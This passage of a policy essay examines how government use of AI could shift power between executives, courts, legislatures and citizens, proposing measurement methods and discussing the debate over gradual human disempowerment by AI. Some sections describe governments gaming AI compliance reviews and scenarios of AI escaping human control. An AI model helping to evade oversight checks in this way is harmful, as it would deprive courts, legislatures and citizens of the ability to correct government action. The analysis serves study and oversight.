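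### The "Robo-Bureaucrat" argument

Legislators learn about many abuses from officials inside the executive, who sometimes also refuse to take part in them. *Robo-Bureaucrat and the Administrative Separation of Powers*, an essay by a California labor lawyer, argues that automation weakens this check. It builds on the legal scholar Jon Michaels's theory that US agencies have their own separation of powers. Political appointees act as the executive. Professional civil servants, who are legally protected from dismissal, act somewhat like judges, and members of the public who comment and complain act like a legislature.

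Software upsets this arrangement because appointees largely determine what it does and can reprogram it if they dislike the results. According to the essay, the remaining officials are likely to become more compliant, partly because they fear a machine will replace them and partly because people tend to trust automated output. The public loses influence too, because it can't see or debate rules inside the software.

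The essay's most striking example is MiDAS, a system Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment insurance fraud, hoping to replace about 400 workers. MiDAS falsely accused more than 34,000 people. This is good evidence that removing staff can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that Michigan's leaders wanted those accusations or that the 400 workers would have stopped them. The essay, which appeared around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, also concedes that automation had not yet significantly displaced federal civil servants.

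Other changes since then may have weakened federal officials more. Caputo reports that a February 2026 rule created a category of career posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will, without the usual procedures and appeals. An official in one of these posts has more reason to stay quiet, whether or not the agency uses AI.

As a remedy, the essay proposes requiring agencies to bargain with unions before automating officials' work. Under current law, federal managers can largely decide alone who or what performs a task. Bargaining would give officials information about a system and could delay its deployment by more than a year. But if the two sides could not agree, a panel of presidential appointees would decide the dispute, and nobody can appeal its decision on the merits. The executive would therefore still make the final decision, and bargaining would delay useful systems as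 much as dangerous ones.

### How many people must cooperate

The simplest measure of officials' independence is the number of people who must cooperate before the government can act. Suppose a ministry wants to stop payments to 10,000 families without legal grounds. If each official handles 200 files, it needs 50 officials. With software, it may need only three people: a manager to give the instruction, a programmer to change a setting, and a colleague to approve the change.

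If each person independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plan to an outsider, the chance that at least one of the 50 officials reports it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. With three people, it is about 14%. The real difference is probably smaller, because people in the same office influence each other and often stay silent together, but the plan is still much harder to keep secret when 50 people know about it.

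An official who refuses to process 200 files protects only 2% of the 10,000 families, and the manager can give those files to somebody else. A programmer who refuses to change the setting protects all 10,000 until the ministry finds a replacement. Automation can therefore leave fewer people able to refuse while giving each of them more power. Researchers should record how much of an action each person could block and for how long, because a programmer whom the ministry can replace within hours is a weak check.

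Refusals also need legal protection. As O'Keefe and colleagues note, US law protects federal employees from punishment at work for refusing to break the law. Researchers could count refusals on legal grounds and check how many of those officials still had the same job and grade a year later. A low count could mean that leaders gave few unlawful orders or that officials were afraid to object. Anonymous surveys that describe an unlawful order and ask officials what they would do could help separate these explanations, especially if researchers run them both before and after an agency automates its work.

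Reports to inspectors general and similar watchdogs are easier to count, but researchers should look at totals as well as rates. If officials in a benefits office make five reports a year for every 1,000 staff, an office of 400 will produce about two a year. If software reduces the office to 40 people, it will produce about one every five years, even though the rate is the same and the remaining staff are just as willing to speak up. AI might offset some of this drop by giving whistleblowers an anonymous way to send information to watchdogs, an idea that O'Keefe and colleagues propose researching.

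A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. In the Netherlands, case managers warned about the effects of the childcare policy, but their warnings either did not reach senior managers or had no effect on them. Ministers appear not to have known how large the problem was. Researchers could follow a sample of warnings and count how many reached a minister, an inspector or the legislature. The Dutch tax administration would have scored badly on this measure even though it still had plenty of human staff.

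### When officials resist elected governments

Officials sometimes resist for bad reasons. Voters may elect a government that promises to simplify a benefit, and unelected officials who prefer the old system may delay the change for years. Any obstacle that stops an abusive minister can also stop one with a mandate. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people disagree about how much bureaucratic friction is appropriate, and see significant benefits in helping presidents carry out their policies. When officials obstruct a program that the legislature has passed, more obedient software would strengthen the legislature as well as the executive.

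Researchers could estimate separately what share of unlawful orders officials stop or report and what share of lawful orders they obstruct, because it would be a mistake to count all resistance as a healthy check. Suppose that before automation, officials stopped 8 of 20 unlawful orders (40%) and obstructed 50 of 500 lawful ones (10%). Afterward, they stop 2 of 20 (10%) and obstruct 5 of 500 (1%). The elected government has become more effective at carrying out lawful policies but also freer to break the law. Whether this change is good overall depends mainly on how much harm the six more unlawful orders cause and whether courts can undo it.

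Lawyers who don't know which party gave an order should judge whether it was lawful, since people tend to admire resistance to governments they dislike. Their judgment can still change when a court reinterprets the law, as in the Dutch case. An official who refused to apply the all-or-nothing rule in 2015 would have defied an interpretation upheld by the highest administrative court, so a researcher at the time would have counted the refusal as obstruction. After the court reversed its interpretation in 2019, the same refusal would have counted as a check on unlawful action. Researchers should record both judgments, because officials can only act on the law as it stands when they receive the order.

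## Separating the effect of AI from politics and law

If courts reverse fewer decisions after an agency automates its work, the software may have contributed little to the change. US agencies adopted AI while the president and the Supreme Court were changing who controls those agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI", two months after the president had ordered them to plan large staff cuts. Anyone who simply compared 2023 with 2026 would attribute the combined effects of AI, the staff-cut order and several court rulings to AI alone.

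### What else moved power in the United States

| Date | Change | Who probably gains, and from whom | What it could change without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | *Loper Bright*: judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes | Courts, from agencies | Agencies lose more cases about what a statute means |
| June 2024 | *Jarkesy*: some civil penalty cases move from agencies to federal courts and juries | Courts, from agencies | Agencies decide fewer penalty cases themselves |
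| January 2025 | The president dismisses inspectors general | The president, from internal watchdogs and Congress | Fewer abuses come to light |
| February and March 2025 | Orders for large staff cuts | Unclear | Fewer people check each case, and queues grow |
| During 2025 | The administration withholds money that Congress had appropriated | The president, from Congress | Programs shrink although the law is the same |
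| February to June 2026 | A rule, and then an order applying it, make some career officials easier to dismiss | The president, from career officials | Officials object less and override software less often |
| June 2026 | *Slaughter*: Congress can't protect trade commissioners from dismissal | The president, from Congress and the commissions | Commissions change policy sooner after an election |

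These changes don't all help the executive. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a doctrine called *Chevron*, under which judges accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), an advocacy group's analysis, found that agencies' readings prevailed in 52 of 91 cases (57%) in the 14 months after the ruling. Earlier studies had put the figure under *Chevron* at 70% or more. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the judge concluded that Congress had left them some discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which the judge thought the text was clear.

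The ruling may not have caused the drop. A Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* described agencies' win rates as "pretty consistent" so far. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) searched about 500,000 published federal decisions dating back to 1875 for disputes over agencies' readings of statutes. Agencies did not consistently win more often in periods when the law told judges to defer to them. Stiglitz suspects that the number of judges and law clerks matters more, because a court with little time has a reason to defer whatever the doctrine. *Loper Bright* probably also matters less for disability claims, which often turn on medical evidence, than for disputes over regulations.

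The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) moves power between a different pair of branches, from Congress to the president. The Court held that the Federal Trade Commission exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to dismiss its members at will. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects that the members of dozens of similar commissions now serve at the president's pleasure. A separate ruling issued the same day exempts the Federal Reserve. Congress could respond by taking back powers it gave to the commissions, or by requiring a supermajority of members for major decisions. But Justice Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto a law that reduced these powers. The ruling does not change how easily courts can overrule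 a commission.

The questions that *Slaughter* left open could matter more for automated decisions. The justices did not decide whether Congress may protect Tax Court judges from dismissal, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may have implications for administrative law judges and civil servants. If a president could dismiss the judges who hear disability claims, those hearings would become less independent even if the agency adopted no AI.

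Staff cuts are the hardest of these changes to separate from AI, because an agency may adopt a tool to do the work of people it has lost. The cuts then affect claimants partly through the software. Researchers would need to compare offices that lost similar numbers of staff but differed in their use of AI. Other changes did not require AI. Carrier and Carothers (2025), in *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, report that the Government Accountability Office had found three violations of the law against withholding appropriated money. They compare the United States with seven other countries and consider the U.S. emphasis on presidential control inside the executive unusual.

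### Comparing offices with and without AI

Stiglitz explains that the effect of a Supreme Court ruling is hard to measure because the ruling applies to every court at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. AI is easier to study because offices adopt it at different times. If a ruling affects all offices equally, researchers can subtract its effect.

Suppose that some of an agency's offices adopt a decision tool and others don't, and researchers record the share of court cases in which judges reverse the agency:

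| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that adopted AI | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Offices that did not | 30% | 26% | −4 points |
| Estimated effect of AI | | | −6 points |

This method is called difference-in-differences. The 4-point fall in the other offices reflects everything that affected both groups, such as new case law or a change in the kinds of claims people make. Without the comparison, researchers would have attributed all 10 points to AI.

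The estimate is right only if the reversal rate in the adopting offices would also have fallen by 4 points without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but earlier years provide some evidence. If the rate in those offices was already falling faster than elsewhere, by an extra 2 points over a period of the same length, the effect of AI would be closer to −4 points. With 500 court cases in each group and period, the estimate's 95% confidence interval would run from about −14 to +2 points, so the tool might have had no effect. With 2,000 cases, it would run from about −10 to −2. The real uncertainty would be larger, because cases from the same office or judge tend to resemble each other.

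A staggered rollout makes the comparison more convincing. An agency could give the tool to 10 of its 40 offices each quarter, in random order so that it doesn't start with its best-run offices and make the tool look better than it is. Researchers could then compare each group with the offices still waiting. Offices that adopted the tool long ago are a poor comparison, because its effects on them may still be growing. If every office adopts the tool at once, researchers could compare the program with a similar one that did not adopt it, such as another benefit with the same kinds of claimants and the same appeal tribunal.

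To help show whether AI caused the 6-point fall in reversals, researchers can also check whether reversals fell more where the tool is used more. A fall of 2 points where it handles a fifth of cases and 9 points where it handles four-fifths would make AI a more plausible cause than a fall of 6 points everywhere. But the offices that use the tool most may also have lost the most staff, so researchers should compare offices with similar staff cuts.

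The other check uses outcomes that AI should not affect. Most adopting offices will still decide some kinds of cases by hand. If reversals of those decisions also fell 5 points more than in the other offices, something other than the tool, such as a new manager or a more lenient local court, probably explains most of the result. To reduce the effect of changes in the judiciary, Stiglitz compares decisions by the same judge before and after a legal change. Researchers could likewise compare how one judge treats automated and manual decisions.

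Informal use of AI could hide a real effect. If officials in the comparison offices paste files into a public chatbot, both groups are using AI and the difference between them shrinks. Researchers should ask officials which AI tools they use, since the agency's list of approved tools may be incomplete.

### Better decisions or weaker review

Even a perfect estimate of −6 points would not show whether power had moved. Courts may reverse fewer decisions because the agency breaks the law less often, because judges miss more of its mistakes, or because people with good cases stop suing, perhaps after a fluent refusal letter persuades them that they have no case.

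The invented figures below show how each explanation could produce the fall from 30% to 20% in the adopting offices, assuming that judges never reverse a lawful decision.

| | Before AI | After: better decisions | After: judges miss more | After: good cases drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful share of all refusals | 10% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Unlawful refusals per 100 taken to court | 40 | 27 | 40 | 27 |
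| Reversals per 100 taken to court | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of unlawful refusals in court that judges reverse | 75% | 74% | 50% | 74% |

Court statistics supply only the third row. To fill in the other rows, researchers would have independent lawyers review a random sample of files, including refusals that nobody challenged. The lawyers would read the original evidence without seeing the date, the software's output, the refusal letter or the result. For each file, they would say which outcomes the law allowed, and the researchers would check whether the agency's decision was one of them.

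Lawyers should read old and new files in random order during the same months, so that any drift in their standards affects both equally. They need the documents the claimant sent, because an AI summary may leave out evidence. Two lawyers should read each file independently, since frequent disagreement would mean that the law is too unclear for a precise error rate.

A large agency could afford this. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in unlawful refusals from 10% to 6% requires about 700 files from each period. If two lawyers spend an hour each on every file, the review takes 2,800 hours. Adding the comparison offices would roughly double the number of files, and estimating the difference between the groups with the same precision would roughly double it again.

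### Why court cases are an unrepresentative sample

The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic account of how cases reach court. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes people take to trial are not a random sample of all disputes, because some are more likely to settle than others. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model. Both sides know the legal standard, but each has only a rough idea of how the facts compare with it. They go to court if:

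P − D > (C − S) / J

P is the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning, and D is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. C is the two sides' total cost of a trial, S is their total cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake. If a trial costs $20,000 more than a settlement and the dispute is worth $100,000, the two estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points for the case to go to trial.

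In a close case, a modest disagreement about the facts is enough to send the parties to court. A claimant who places the case exactly on the legal standard sees a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant's view of the facts is one standard deviation less favorable to the claimant, the defendant puts that chance at 16%. The estimates are 34 points apart, so the parties don't settle. When the claimant's case is plainly weak, the same disagreement might produce estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, and they settle. Courts therefore hear mostly close cases, whatever the agency's decisions are like overall.

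Priest and Klein also predicted that claimants would win about half of trials as both sides got better at predicting the result. Klerman and Lee report that this prediction has only modest empirical support, but that a large body of evidence confirms that litigated cases are unrepresentative. They also argue that win rates can reveal something about the law. A change in reversals is therefore still a reason to investigate, even if it can't be used to measure the agency's error rate.

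The model also predicts that a defendant with more to lose than the claimant could gain will win more than half of its trials, and this prediction has partial empirical support. An agency with shared software is in that position, because one ruling could affect thousands of other cases. It has a strong reason to settle with the claimants who have the best cases, which would make its record in court look excellent. This is another reason to count settlements separately and to check whether they concern the same rule.

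Selection is a smaller problem for major regulations. Stiglitz notes that US agencies issue only about 75 major rules a year, and that the Environmental Protection Agency once found that opponents had challenged 80% of its rules. Because so few major rules never reach court, researchers can calculate the best and worst possible results. Suppose that 60 of 75 rules reach court and the agency wins 36 of those cases, or 60%. Its win rate across all 75 rules would be 48% if it lost the other 15 and 68% if it won them.

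The same calculation is useless for mass decisions. If 18,000 of a million refusals reach court and judges uphold 55% of those 18,000, the share of all refusals that judges would uphold could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Only a sample of the unchallenged refusals can narrow that range.

Agencies may also change what they do when review weakens. Stiglitz models an agency that chooses how boldly to read a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each judge upholds readings up to a personal limit, and a bolder reading is worth more to the agency if it survives. If the judges' limits are spread evenly along the scale, the agency does best at 0.5 and wins 50% of its cases. If every judge then becomes willing to accept readings 0.2 bolder than before, an agency that stayed at 0.5 would win 70%, but its best choice is now 0.6, where it wins 60%. In this example, the win rate rises by 10 percentage points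 instead of 20 because the agency reads the statute more boldly, so the win rate understates how far review has weakened.

### Satisfying the checks while evading their purpose

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a formal model of how a later government could learn to pass an agency's compliance checks. Because AI output is uncertain, agencies need standard criteria and records to make it legally defensible. These create a stable boundary between actions that pass internal review and those it flags. A new government that wants to weaken checks on its power can redraft a policy until it passes. In a traditional agency, the government would have needed many officials to cooperate.

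In a simplified version of the model, the chance that such a government finds at least one damaging action that passes is:

Chance = 1 − e^−(b + k × x × s)

Here b is the risk without standardized AI review, and k is higher when safeguards are weaker. The share of the agency's work that goes through AI review is x, and s is how standardized that review is. If b is 0.1, k is 1, x is 0.3 and s is 0.5, the chance is 22%. Raising x to 0.8 and s to 0.9 increases the chance to 56%. Safeguards that halve k would then lower it to 37%. Peterson suggests limiting how many drafts political leaders can test, separating the people who evaluate a policy from those who carry it out, and reversing unlawful actions faster.

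In the model, early standardization makes blatant abuse easier to detect, and standardization becomes harmful only when more of it helps insiders more than it helps overseers. The model therefore does not imply that agencies should keep worse records. Peterson offers no data, so we don't know where that point lies. The result also depends on legal gray areas remaining large, and Peterson accepts that clearer rules could shrink them. The model predicts that after a change of government, actions that pass internal review but provoke public challenges should be more common in agencies with broad, standardized AI review, especially where leaders can see the feedback and try again. Researchers could test this if agencies kept every rejected draft, which would also identify policies that passed only after many attempts and so deserve more scrutiny.

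The indicators in a study of automation are open to the same tactic. If a legislature required officials to change at least 2% of the software's recommendations, managers could have them alter payment dates and leave every refusal in place. Counting only changes that affect whether or how much someone is paid would stop that trick. Blind re-examination is harder to prepare for, because the agency doesn't know which files the lawyers will draw. But an agency could learn to satisfy a fixed checklist, so the lawyers should judge each case as a whole, and the group of lawyers should change from year to year.

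### When the executive controls the data

Most of the necessary records belong to the branch whose power researchers want to measure. Carrier and Carothers recount that in August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak employment figures. An official who compiles embarrassing statistics on benefit refusals might reasonably fear the same treatment, although the firing doesn't show that anyone later altered the employment figures.

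Figures are rarely missing at random. Suppose an agency has 100 equally busy offices, and 20 of them stop reporting how often officials override the software. The other 80 report an average of 4%. If officials in the 20 offices never override it, the true average for the agency is 3.2%. If they override it in 12% of cases, the true average is 5.6%. Researchers should publish this range instead of just the average for the offices that reported. They should also check whether those that stopped had unusual figures beforehand or had just adopted a new tool.

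Some evidence exists outside the executive. Courts hold their own case files, legal aid groups see refusal letters, and surveys can reach people who never appealed. These sources can't show what the software recommended, so an independent body also needs the agency's logs. A legislature could require agencies to deposit a copy of their logs each month with its own auditor. The auditor could then detect later changes by comparing the agency's records with the deposited copy. This comparison would not catch records falsified before they were deposited, but checking a sample against claimants' own letters might.

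### One index or several indicators

A single score for the balance of power would be easy to report and track. It would also make it harder for researchers to pick whichever indicator supports their argument. With 20 unrelated indicators and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to change when nothing has. Choosing three or four main indicators before seeing the data would largely solve this problem without a single score.

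An average can hide a serious failure. Suppose one agency scores 0.7 out of 1 on each of four stages: notice, access to a tribunal, fair rulings and compliance. Another scores 0.1 on access to a tribunal and 0.9 on the other three. Both average 0.7, but hardly anyone can challenge the second agency. Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root gives 0.7 for the first agency and about 0.52 for the second. This method reflects the need to get through every stage, but it still doesn't show which stage failed.

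An index would also combine shifts that readers need to see separately. If *Loper Bright* gave courts more power over agencies while *Slaughter* gave the president more power over commissions, the two shifts might cancel out in a single score even though both relationships had changed. And an agency could raise its score by improving whichever part was easiest, perhaps by sending clearer letters while leaving an unlawful rule in its software.

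Separate indicators for each pair of branches are better than a single overall score. Researchers who still need a single score should publish its components alongside it, fix the weights in advance, and show how much the score changes under other reasonable weights.

### A minimum dataset

A study that could separate AI from other causes would need at least these records:

| Record | Minimum contents | Main use |
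|---|---|---|
| Each decision | Case number without a name, office, program, date, software version, output, final outcome, official's time on the case, reasons sent | Shows what the software did and whether an official changed the result |
| Each challenge | Date, reviewing body, concession or ruling, date of relief, whether the agency reopened similar cases | Shows whether review changed the outcome for this person and for others |
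| Each office and month | Caseload, staff numbers, job protection, date of adopting each tool, share of cases that use it | Separates AI from staff cuts and allows a test of heavier use |
| Each software or policy change | Old and new versions, outcomes on a fixed set of test files, who approved it, rejected drafts | Dates a change in the rule and reveals repeated attempts to pass review |
| Outside events | Court rulings, statutes, dismissals, budget changes, numbers of judges | Identifies other causes that began at the same time |
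| Re-examined sample | Original evidence, outcomes that two independent lawyers consider lawful | Distinguishes better decisions from weaker review |
| Missing data | What is missing, since when, and the agency's explanation | Allows honest ranges and shows whether gaps follow adoption |

The data should include a comparison group and cover at least two years before the first office adopts the tool, so that researchers can check whether the groups were already diverging. Many of the records contain medical or financial details, so the legislature's auditor could hold them and let approved researchers work on them in a secure system. The public would see only totals that cover enough people to protect individuals' privacy.

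An agency that can't collect all of this should start with the data it couldn't reconstruct later. Lawyers can re-examine a 2024 refusal in 2030 if the evidence still exists, but nobody can recover an overwritten threshold or a deleted draft. The most urgent steps are to keep every version of the software, record the date each office began using it, and preserve a random sample of complete files from before that date.

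## What the indicators can show about gradual disempowerment

Good records could show that AI helped an executive evade oversight by the courts. Gradual disempowerment would be a much larger change, in which humans, including presidents and ministers, lose influence. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI could make that loss permanent. A shift in power between branches might be an early part of this process or an ordinary power grab that leaves humans in charge.

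### Why governments need their citizens

Voting gives citizens some explicit control over the state. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens also have implicit control, because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices, and serve in the police and army. Even rulers who care little about their citizens therefore have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. AI weakens that reason, because if AI companies paid most of the taxes and software did most of the state's work, a general strike would harm the government much less. Elections could continue, but citizens would have little leverage over a government that ignored the result.

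States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent for gradual disempowerment. They can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, and many give those citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a well-established democracy before it found oil. But Norway still needs its citizens' labor, which AI might also replace.

For politics, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation (as a sign of whether people can still understand it), the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. These are closer to research topics than to measures, because they lack formulas, data sources and thresholds. A reader commenting in the online discussion *Gradual disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers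 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also think gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition.

Tax law was complicated long before AI, so complexity alone is weak evidence. The role of AI is ambiguous because, as the blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, measures of adoption rarely distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is the most promising of the three indicators. Researchers could measure it by the correction rate, or by the number of days between an amendment and the matching change in an agency's software.

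None of these political metrics measures how much the government depends on people's money and work, which is central to the argument. Researchers could track the share of government revenue that comes from people's wages and spending, and the share of essential services that could continue through a month-long strike by officials. If wages and household spending supplied 70% of revenue today and 30% in 2040, citizens would have lost some leverage even if every court and legislature worked as before.

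### Two outcomes that look alike

Suppose a benefits agency's correction rate falls, legislators wait longer for answers, and officials almost never override the software. This could mean that leaders are gaining power over courts and legislatures, as Rozenshtein predicts for the US presidency, or that power is passing to systems no branch controls and leaders are losing it too. The remedies differ, because a stricter court order can restrain a president but does little to help a cabinet that can't change its own software.

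*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to analyze decisive coalitions. These are groups that can settle an outcome if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

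Suppose a benefit cut takes effect only if the president and either the legislature or the high court support it. There are two minimal coalitions, the president with the legislature and the president with the court. If the president becomes able to act alone, there is one minimal coalition with one member. The same is true if the software determines the outcome and nobody can change it, except that the one member is the software. Only the coalition's membership distinguishes these two cases, since the number and size of coalitions are the same. Moon and Boudreaux's formal end state, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, has the same ambiguity because an ordinary dictator would also fit it.

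The constitution will go on listing the president and the cabinet as decision-makers in either case, so researchers need to test what leaders can actually do:

- *Predict.* Before a change takes effect, the minister's office estimates how many outcomes it will alter, and an auditor later checks the estimate. Asking about individual cases would be too strict, because no minister could ever predict what each examiner would decide.
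- *Explain.* The office states why the system reached a sample of outcomes, and the auditor reruns the software to check whether those reasons were decisive.
- *Reverse.* The minister orders the agency to restore an earlier rule, or to decide 1,000 cases by hand. The auditor records how long this takes and whether the agency needs the vendor's help.

The minister's staff can help, as they always have, but they shouldn't simply ask the system for the answers. The auditor could also slip a few clearly wrong recommendations into the files advisers approve. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests this method for finding people who approve recommendations without checking them. A reply to that post warns that such tests mostly catch failures somebody expected. The tests could also miss an adviser who notices a mistake but says nothing for fear of liability.

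### An obedient system and an unchangeable one

In one hypothetical country, the president's AI officials carry out every instruction. In another, the cabinet's benefits software has been updated so many times that nobody left in the ministry understands it. A court in each country rules that the software unlawfully refuses benefits to people with irregular earnings. Six months later the software still refuses them, and officials have overridden almost none of the refusals. The invented test results below nevertheless differ greatly between the two countries.

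| Test | President with obedient AI officials | Cabinet that can't change its software |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the extra refusals from a new savings limit | Forecast 12,000, actual 11,700 | Forecast 12,000, actual 31,000 |
| Explain refusals: share that change when the auditor alters the stated reason | 95% | 20% |
| Reverse a rule that the leaders want to drop | 3 days | 14 months, with the vendor's help |
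| Carry out the court's order | Not done after 6 months | Not done after 6 months |

The most useful comparison is between changes that leaders want and changes that courts order. The president's agency can change a rule in three days, so its failure to obey the court is a choice, whereas the cabinet can't quickly make even the changes it wants. Governments that don't want to obey will often say they can't, as British ministers did when they cited the cost of rebuilding Universal Credit. Researchers could check that defense by finding out how often ministers changed the same system for their own purposes and how much those changes cost.

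If the vendor can change the software but the cabinet can't, power has moved to a company. Courts and legislatures may still be able to regulate that company, and the cabinet might regain control by renegotiating the contract or hiring engineers. It is more worrying if the vendor can't predict or reverse the system's behavior either.

A president could pass all three tests and still lose influence through what Moon and Boudreaux call AI agenda control, where AI systems shape which options reach human decision-makers. To test for this, a separate team could prepare options for 20 decisions without using the system, and researchers could count how often the president prefers an option the system left out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how individuals use language models, argues that deference is disempowering only under certain conditions, such as when it distorts people's view of reality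 or leads them to make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs. A president who reads the alternatives and still accepts the system's recommendation all 20 times has lost much less influence than one who never sees the alternatives.

### From a shift between branches to disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe permanent disempowerment as a chain. AI takes over consequential authority, meaningful human agency erodes, and realistic ways of restoring it disappear. They stress that each step needs its own argument and that delegation alone doesn't establish the end of the chain, because humans may still be able to replace the system or revise the arrangement. An argument that starts with an interbranch shift needs at least these premises:

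1. AI, and not just politics or law, caused courts or legislatures to lose power over outcomes.
2. Ordinary citizens lost influence as a result.
3. The leaders who gained power then lose it to systems that nobody controls.
4. Resistance, competition and differences between countries don't restore human influence.
5. The loss becomes permanent.

Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion a chance of about 17%. Records from benefits agencies can test whether AI caused the shift, and they provide some evidence of its effect on citizens. They provide much less evidence about the other premises, although the tests for ministers would help show whether leaders are losing control.

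In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that leaders would lose control. He argues that the most convincing versions of the disempowerment thesis either need misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue the goals people intend for it, or end with power concentrated in a few people. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn that they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to coordinate against it. He guesses that everyone being disempowered even though technical alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. On this view, obedient AI officials are a much greater danger than unchangeable software.

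Defenders of the thesis reply that someone can lose real power while keeping formal power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money. A government's AI systems might likewise serve the institution instead of the person nominally in charge. Critics answer that the British monarchy's loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown.

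Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". Defenders say that disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developers want and approve of, and resolves conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. They would concede more if "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson thinks AI that met even the weaker standard would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying. Repeated tests of whether leaders can predict and reverse what AI systems do could bear on this disagreement. Davidson's objection would be weaker if ministers in several countries did steadily worse with systems that their developers considered well behaved, and stronger if leaders kept passing the tests while courts and citizens lost influence.

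Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because well-aligned AI could be more competent than officials and give people more effective control over events. This is plausible for a benefits system that applies the legislature's rule more accurately than officials did, so a fall in human involvement shouldn't count as disempowerment by itself. The argument depends on someone being able to check that the AI is well aligned and take the work back if it isn't.

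### Resistance and correction

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it, when people interpret what AI is doing to them, organize and resist. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI differently because their institutions differ, so a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely. Jedlička doesn't conclude that the future is safe, and warns that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke sudden social conflict.

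Not all of the examples support this objection. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because the studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of dependence. Resistance may therefore work best early, while the state still needs the people resisting. Measuring how much of an agency's work could continue during a strike would show whether the state still needs them.

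On whether disempowerment would be permanent, Davidson argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair partly support this, since both governments eventually abandoned the harmful rule. But they took years to do so, and they acted under pressure from judges, legislators and journalists who could still find out what had happened. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment thesis add that leaders may knowingly give up long-term control for short-term advantage, and that rivals who would all gain from cooperating may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

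### Strong courts and weak citizens

Courts could keep all their power while most citizens lost theirs. Suppose judges settle every dispute with the executive quickly, and agencies correct their software for everyone after each ruling. Suppose also that most people no longer earn wages and nearly all income goes to a small group who own AI companies and other capital, roughly the concentration of wealth that Davidson considers likely. Judges would enforce property rights and contracts that mainly benefited that group. The country could keep a V-Dem score of 0.9 for judicial constraints, and its correction rate might even rise.

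The legislature could remain as strong against the president as before, even if its members relied on the same few companies for campaign money and for the tools they used to draft laws. Indicators of the balance between branches would not detect this disempowerment of citizens. They could also falsely suggest disempowerment, for example when an elected president overcomes judges who had blocked a policy that most voters wanted. Weaker courts would still be a reason to worry about later abuses, but citizens would not have lost influence over that policy.

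Researchers therefore need separate measures of citizens' influence. They could follow several hundred proposed policies and record which groups supported each one and whether the government adopted it. Suppose the government at first adopts 45% of the policies that most people in the poorer half of the population support, but ten years later adopts only 30%, while the rate for policies that the richest tenth support stays at 50%. Poorer citizens would have lost influence even if the balance of power between the branches had not changed. To show that AI was responsible, researchers would still need comparisons like those between offices with and without it, which are harder to make for a whole country.

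### What citizens notice

Public opinion may be a poor warning sign, because people can like what AI does for them while feeling less in control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with a survey experiment in the United Kingdom. They recruited people through an online panel, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and political affiliation, and analyzed answers from 1,198 of them. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. The experiment randomly varied whether a description covered:

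- officials doing the work, as they do now;
- AI doing routine parts of it, with benefits such as greater efficiency;
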